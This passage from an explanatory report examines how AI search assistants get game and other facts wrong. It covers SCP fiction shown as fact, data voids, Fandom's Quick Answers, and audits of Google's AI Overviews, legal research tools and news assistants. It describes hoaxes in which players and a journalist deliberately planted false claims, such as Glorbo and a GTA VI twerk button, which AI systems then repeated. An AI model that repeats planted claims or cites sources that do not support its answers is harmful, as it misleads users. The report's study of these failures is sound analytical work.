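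The false answer that Young Horses' co-founder blamed on AI was a *featured snippet*, a passage that Google copies from a web page and displays above the other results. Google uses AI to choose the passage, but not to write it. Google produced a false answer just by choosing the wrong source, as it did when its search summary announced a sequel to *Encanto*.

Idea Wiki's home page explains that the site is for fans' ideas, but a search that returns one passage from one page omits that explanation. Such an explanation can also be lost when a developer splits a wiki into chunks, unless each chunk is labeled with the kind of site it came from.

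AI Overviews had similar trouble with the SCP Foundation, a large collaborative horror project whose writers describe imaginary objects and creatures in the style of official research files. In June 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* that the magazine Futurism had found at least 20 Overviews that presented these inventions as fact. One described SCP-565, a human head that crawls across the seabed like a crab, and cited DNA and dental records that identified the dead man. It also directed the reader to the "official" document.

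Another Overview was about SCP-426, a toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as though they were the toaster. The Overview began "Hello, I am SCP-426" and continued in the first person, as the story does, so the model had probably followed its source closely.

Most people who search for "SCP-565" are probably fans who want the story, and for them these answers were accurate. Similarly, a player who asks what scares a cave spider doesn't need to hear that cave spiders aren't real. An assistant has to work out whether a question is about the story or the real world, which is hard when the query is only "SCP-565". Stating once that the subject is fictional would serve both kinds of reader.

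When Digital Trends later repeated the searches, some Overviews had changed to include the word "fictional", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026). WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) reports that another check could not reproduce the answer about the crawling head, and that Google's separate AI Mode labelled it as fiction. Google may have fixed the problem, or the answers may vary from one search to the next. Futurism didn't report how many searches it made to find its 20 cases.

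### Planted claims and data voids

Players have also planted false information. In July 2023, members of a Reddit forum about *World of Warcraft* noticed that a gaming site was turning their discussions into articles, apparently with AI. According to Know Your Meme, one member posted that they were thrilled about the arrival of Glorbo, a feature that doesn't exist. Others joined in, and the site soon published an article that treated Glorbo and several other invented features as real, according to the BBC's *Warcraft fans trick AI article bot with Glorbo hoax*.

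Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* identifies the site as The Portal, the blog of a gaming app called Z League. No chat assistant is known to have repeated the claim. But once the article existed, a search could find what looked like a news report about Glorbo as well as the forum posts behind it.

Two years later, a similar trick worked on Google. Between July and September 2025, a YouTuber named Jeffery Phillips spread the claim that *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which had not been released, would have a button to make the character twerk. GamesRadar+ reported that he started on Reddit because he believed Google's AI favoured popular threads there, then added TikTok videos, fake pictures of the controls and a song. An AI Overview eventually repeated the claim. Phillips wanted to show how easily misinformation could fool the system, according to The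 Daily Dot's *I tricked the AI*. Most of the evidence comes from his own video, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how long the answer lasted.

An unreleased game is a good subject for a hoax because nobody can check the hoax's claims by playing the game. As with the trinkets in *Trash Goblin*, reliable pages were also unlikely to rule out something that nobody had put in the game.

Google calls this kind of gap a *data void*, a topic on which little good content exists. It used the term in a blog post about two weeks after launching AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Someone had asked how many rocks a person should eat. Hardly anyone had searched for that before, and few serious pages discussed it, but a satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished it. The Overview gave the article's answer and linked to it.

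A data void works against retrieval because a search can only rank the pages that exist. If a joke is the only page on a question, it comes first because there are no better pages to outrank it, and the answer drawn from it is grounded but false. In the same post, Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate as other products do, and that their mistakes usually come from misread questions, misread pages or a lack of good information. That claim relies on a narrower definition of hallucination.

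Google responded by showing fewer Overviews for nonsensical questions, limiting satire and using less user-generated content where it could give misleading advice. The last measure is hard to apply to games, because user-generated wikis and forums are often the only places that cover a game in detail. A filter strict enough to exclude every joke about *World of Warcraft* might also exclude much of the accurate information players have written about it.

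Small games are particularly exposed to data voids. In August 2026, the developer of *Operation Octo*, a little-known tower defence game, reported that Google's AI had told a player the name of a character that the developer had never announced. Nobody has established how the AI produced the name. TechSpot (2026) reported that when others later tried the question, the answer cited the developer's Reddit post about the incident. The name was correct, but if it had been wrong, a complaint about the false answer could have become its source.

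### Quick Answers

Fandom put generated answers on the wikis themselves through a feature called Quick Answers. It took popular questions from search engines, had a model answer them from the wiki's articles, and displayed the answers on the relevant pages, but only to logged-out readers. According to Fandom's help page, the aim was to make the content easy for Google to pick up so that the wiki would rank higher in search results.

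Fandom began testing its AI-generated answers feature in August 2023. Editors complained that the answers were often wrong and sometimes inappropriate, and Fandom paused the feature in September, according to The Verge Today. The *Hollow Knight* editors, who said the feature prompted them to leave, found bad grammar and details from unrelated games and stories in the answers. They could not correct or remove them. They thought Fandom hadn't bothered to test the model, though they acknowledged that it withdrew the feature quickly.

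Fandom gives a more favourable account but concedes part of this. In an early help page, *Quick Answers*, the company admitted to "some accuracy issues" once it generated answers in large numbers, and explained that writing them by hand would have taken too much work. In an early 2024 staff post, *Updates on Quick Answers and Adding a Vetting Period*, Pikushi described a trial on 12 wikis. Most of the feedback was positive, the most common request was for more questions, and views rose by 1.5% on pages with the feature.

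Both accounts can be true. The *Hollow Knight* editors received the first version without any controls, while the trial wikis had a dashboard for editing answers and worked directly with Fandom's staff. The 1.5% measures visits, not accuracy, and Pikushi gave no figure for similar pages without the feature. Neither side published the share of answers that were wrong.

Fandom relaunched Quick Answers in February 2024, announcing it as a way to save editors time (Fandom, 2024). Wikis could decline the feature, and editors could review its answers. By default, the system adds three to five answers for each of ten pages a week, so a wiki's editors would have 30 to 50 new answers to check every week. They have 30 days to check them, after which unchecked answers are published anyway. Because logged-in users don't see the answers on the pages, editors are unlikely to notice mistakes during their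 normal work.

Quick Answers is a useful case because each question was already matched to a wiki page, so the search could hardly fail. The model was supposed to answer from the wiki, but some answers contained details from other games, which suggests that it also drew on parametric knowledge. Fandom never explained the errors. Wrong answers also appeared on the wiki pages themselves, in a format designed for Google to find. An assistant could then have cited the wiki for a claim that no editor had written, but no such case is documented.

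Wikipedia's editors similarly objected to machine-written summaries at the top of articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, then paused the experiment, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*.

### Machine-written guides and bans on generated text

Outside the wikis, people are already selling generated game guides. *A Reminder That AI Grifters Are Also Selling Fake Video Game Guidebooks* (Plunkett, 2026) describes books on Amazon that were full of errors and vague advice. One, for *Resident Evil Requiem*, was labeled official and complete, and included text copied from a website's walkthrough. It stopped partway through the game, at the last point websites were allowed to cover before release. Amazon also listed guides to games that nobody could play yet. Most of the books seemed never to have sold a copy, so they probably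 misled few readers directly.

Some wikis have responded by banning generated text. The Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki (2025) did so in July 2025, after Fandom announced an experiment in translating wikis with AI. Its administrators objected to the environmental impact, the risk of plagiarism and the quality. They cited a German version of one of Fandom's own announcements, in which a native speaker had found odd and imprecise vocabulary. In the same announcement, Fandom described the translations as a starting point for human editors and said participation was optional.

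Bans on generated text are hard to enforce. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reviews studies that used detection software and found a growing share of generated text in new Wikipedia articles. Editors can also be accused wrongly. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years reported a false accusation of adding generated text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. A strict policy could therefore drive away some of the people a wiki depends on.

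### Whether lost visits reduce editing

A player who gets an answer from an assistant may never visit the wiki, and so never become one of its editors. A games journalist at GeekWire made this argument in March 2026, after Microsoft demonstrated Gaming Copilot answering questions from online guides without naming them. The journalist, who also produces game guides and so has a stake in the matter, argued that if the assistant took away the guides' readers, there would soon be no guides for it to use. Microsoft said it was looking into paying for such content.

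The argument has two steps: assistants reduce visits, and fewer visits reduce editing. The first has good support, at least for Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that AI Overviews reached American users in May 2024 but were not on by default in the European Union until 2025. They compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles:

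| Average monthly search visits per article | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Change | −15.7% | −10.8% |

Visits fell in both languages, so AI Overviews can't be responsible for the whole decline. If the English articles had lost only 10.8%, they would have had about 3,764 visits each. They had 3,559, so the researchers estimate that AI Overviews reduced visits by 5.45%. A comparison with French gave 4.82%. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. The method assumes that nothing else reduced English visits more than German or French ones in those months.

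However, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the Overviews often link to Reddit. A wiki that an assistant cites prominently might also gain some visitors.

Evidence for the second step is much weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers (404 Media, *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*). Lyu, Siderius and colleagues tested something close to this (*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, 2025). They asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia article for each of 2,206 recent, popular Wikipedia titles, then divided the titles by how closely the generated article resembled the real one. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate should have suffered most after its launch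 in November 2022.

Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT could imitate did worse than the others by about 29,000 views a month, a statistically significant difference. They also did worse by about seven edits a month, but that could be chance (95% confidence interval roughly −14 to 0). Articles older than ten months showed no clear difference in editing. The researchers' charts show that activity on the articles ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed. The gap opened because the other articles gained views and edits, so there is little sign that editors left.

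*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) examined the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and set policy. Activity on these pages dropped when ChatGPT came out, but the study found no lasting change in the trend beyond what changes in article editing would predict. It also cites earlier work linking the number of readers to the number of contributors. This could be because readers become editors, good editing attracts readers, or both numbers depend on how interesting the subject is.

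No study of this kind seems to cover game wikis. If 85% of their visits come from Google, as Lee estimates, they could lose many of those visits to answers shown on the results page. But editors seem to care about more than visits. Lee reports that the number of editors doubles on average when a wiki leaves Fandom, even though the wiki usually starts with far fewer visitors after the move. Lee has an interest in encouraging such moves, and a newly independent wiki may attract unusual enthusiasm.

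## Audits of search assistants in public use

Players mostly use finished products rather than systems built by researchers. A product such as Google's AI Overviews combines a model, a search engine and the open web, and the company can change any of them without notice. Auditors ask the product a fixed set of questions and grade every answer, so they can measure the error rate of what people actually use. But an auditor usually sees only the answer and its links, and can't find out which part of the system failed by holding the search constant, as Thakur and colleagues could by giving every model the same copy of a wiki.

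### Two rounds of AI Overviews

In April 2026, The New York Times published an audit of Google's AI Overviews that it had requested from Oumi, an AI start-up. According to the article, republished as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI designed for testing models without the web. It ran them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

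Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the method:

1. A program searched Google for each question and took a screenshot of the Overview. If none appeared, it tried again.
2. Software turned the screenshot into text and collected the passages that the links pointed to.
3. GPT-5 judged whether the Overview gave SimpleQA's answer.
4. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each claim.

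Oumi kept only the Overviews whose links all pointed to particular passages that the program could find. For Gemini 3, that left 1,609:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The 37% and 56% seem to come from the 158 questions that had usable Overviews in both rounds, not from 4,326 questions. In Webb's chart they are shares of all answers, but the newspaper reported them as shares of correct answers, which would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

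### Correct answers with links that don't support them

Suppose a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The assistant correctly answers 4, but links to a page that covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond. A player who opens the link has no more reason to believe this answer than to believe Llama's answer of 8.

This can happen in several ways. The model may have produced the number from its training data and cited a page on a related subject. The search may have found the number on a page that the product didn't cite. Or the number may appear further down the cited page, outside the linked passage.

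The last possibility affects Oumi's results, because HallOumi++ checked claims against the linked passages, not the whole pages. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may also use other text on those pages, or sources it doesn't display. A player who read the entire page would find support for some of the "unsupported" claims.

The test of support was also strict, since a single unsupported claim failed an Overview. The 1,609 Overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the passages supported 67% of them. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, an Overview with three claims would pass 0.67³, or 30%, of the time, and a longer one would pass less often. Webb doesn't report how long the Gemini 2 answers were, so part of the increase could come from Gemini 3 writing longer answers.

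The correctness test, by contrast, covered only the question asked. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that correctly gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death but got the date of his death wrong. If the question was about his age, that answer would have counted as correct.

Checking the links would not reliably expose wrong answers either. Webb's percentages imply that the passages supported about 68% of the claims in correct Overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. An unsupported claim is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. A player who rejected every answer containing one would have discarded 842 correct answers.

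An answer can also be false even if the page it links to supports it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had invented. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs competitively and cited the championship.

### Objections to the Oumi audit

A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. If about 3% of the answer key is wrong, those mistakes could account for up to a third of the 9% of Overviews that Oumi marked incorrect. Google prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on the two sets, but 3 points is large relative to an error rate of 9%.

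The second objection also has some force. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI included a question in SimpleQA only if at least one model had failed it, which makes the set harder than everyday searches. But the set is easier in one respect than a set about games would be, because its answers aren't supposed to change. The Decoder also notes that Oumi didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

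The newspaper nevertheless used the error rate to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The estimate assumes that every search produces an Overview, but Oumi's program had to repeat some searches because none appeared. It also assumes that every search is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

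Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's post advertises that platform. HallOumi++ was not public when the post appeared, so outsiders could not rerun that part of the test. Someone at Oumi checked HallOumi++'s judgements on a small sample of 25 correct Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The accuracy figures don't depend on HallOumi++, because GPT-5 did that grading.

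### Tracing an error to its cause

Opening the links can sometimes show why an answer was wrong. Asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. One link led to a Facebook page without the date, another to an inexact travel blog, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Better sources would have prevented the error, though a better model might also have detected the conflict.

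Google reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him. As with the cave spider, the system found the right page but gave the wrong answer.

Most comparisons are harder to interpret. Google changed the model between October and February, but it may also have changed the search or the way it chooses links, and the web changed too. Oumi's two rounds show that the product became more accurate and its links less complete, but they don't show that Gemini 3 caused either change.

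The benefit of search is equally hard to isolate. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 alone was wrong 28% of the time, while AI Overviews were wrong 9% of the time in Oumi's February round. Search probably explains much of that gap, but the questions and graders may have differed, and The Decoder suspects that Google's search was running a less capable version of Gemini 3.

### Legal research with vetted sources

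One possible remedy is to search a professionally maintained collection instead of the open web. Legal research companies already do this, and some advertised their products as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) tested three of these products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

The researchers ran the tests in spring 2024 and described them in a preprint that year. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't later select the ones that the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular courts or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal expertise graded the answers. Another grader independently labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the first label 85.4% of the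 time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. By this rule, many of the Overviews that Oumi counted as correct would be hallucinations, so the two studies' headline rates aren't comparable. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The approximate results, in percent, were:

| Product | Accurate and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
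|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

GPT-4, answering without documents, hallucinated more often than all three products. But the answers that the two Thomson Reuters products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison probably favours the products, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to guess.

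Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law.

Magesh and colleagues could do more than most auditors to identify causes because the products listed the documents they had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Some answers had several causes, and the researchers couldn't see exactly which text the model had received. Even so, the figures suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw needed a model that interpreted the retrieved documents more accurately.

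One of Westlaw's misreadings involved a lawsuit about *Second Life*, an online virtual world. According to Westlaw's answer, the court had recognised participants' intellectual property in what they created there, but the court was only describing what the defendant, the company behind *Second Life*, had announced.

Other errors presented outdated law as current, much as an assistant might rely on a wiki page that predates a patch. Practical Law answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal and one mentioned it in the title. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, and cited the case that had struck it down. A legal database has to keep superseded rules, so even when its documents have been vetted, an assistant must still work out which rule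 applies now.

Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any cases its database had flagged as overruled. If so, a filter meant to exclude bad sources left the false statement in place and removed the user's best means of checking it. A game assistant would have the same fault if it used outdated wiki pages and then hid the links to them.

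These scores are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor West's CoCounsel, released that August. The study also used deliberately difficult questions, so its rates do not represent performance on a lawyer's average query.

### Later legal tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three newer specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT using web search. Law firms contributed 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), although their shorter answers may have lost marks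 for leaving things out.

The curated collections made more difference to citation quality, on which the specialist products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. ChatGPT's citations were better in only one category, questions that needed the latest information. A restricted collection, such as a saved copy of a wiki, can lag behind the web on such questions.

The accuracy scores are averages that include partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinations. The questions named the jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the test doesn't show whether their products have improved.

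Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test products from both companies, but on a different task. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had a given rule on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules that existed. Westlaw's tool found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. A player who asks for every item with a certain property needs the same kind of exhaustive search.

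The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. They raised this to 92% after examining its apparent errors and finding that government lawyers had left some rules out of the survey used as the answer key. They didn't correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, so only the 83% can be fairly compared with them. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background that the other systems received.

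Even professionals don't always check these products' answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### News answers

Oumi and the legal researchers combined facts and sources in their grading in different ways. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, graded facts and sources separately. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers from the free versions of four assistants to 30 questions from their audiences. DW, one of the broadcasters, reported that journalists rated 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

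The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, and accuracy came next, at 20%. The assistants differed as follows, in percent:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |

Gemini's sourcing was far worse than that of the other three assistants, but all four had significant accuracy problems in a similar share of their answers, from 18% to 22%. The quality of an assistant's sourcing is therefore a poor guide to how often it gets facts right, and a company could improve either without improving the other.

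In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims such as "according to Radio France" that were wrong or impossible to verify. Most questions began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that this request prompted the claims. Gemini might make them less often when people ask questions without that request.

Some of the citations were real but useless. In an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one on first-class train seats and one on a 2012 mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". They can make an answer look well researched to readers who don't open them.

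The assistants had more trouble with facts that were changing than with settled ones. Of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Relying on a BBC article from 2006, it also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

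The journalists also recorded assistants denying the premises of questions. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but said that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Qwen3 made the same mistake about copper horse armour.

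The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, which included questions that individual broadcasters added. Some news questions had no known answer at the time, so answering nearly everything is not necessarily a strength.

The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Whether a problem counts as "significant" is also partly a matter of judgement. The assistants have changed since they were tested, when ChatGPT was using GPT-4o and Gemini was using 2.5 Flash. Among the answers the BBC assessed, the share with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%.

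### Auditing a game assistant

None of these audits reports a separate score for video games. It is unclear whether any outside group has systematically audited a released game assistant such as Gaming Copilot. NetEase's test of its assistant comes close because it used players' questions, but the company ran the test itself.

An outside audit would be cheaper than the legal one, because a grader with a copy of the game can check many answers in minutes. The auditors would need to record the date and the game's version with every answer, since a patch could make a correct answer wrong the next day. They would also need to ask each question several times, because AI Overviews can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart.

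If the auditors saved every linked page alongside the answer, they could grade the fact and the link separately. They could then give the saved pages directly to a similar model. If it answered correctly from them, the original error probably came from how the product selected or read the text. If the pages lacked the fact, the auditors could check whether the game's wiki had it.
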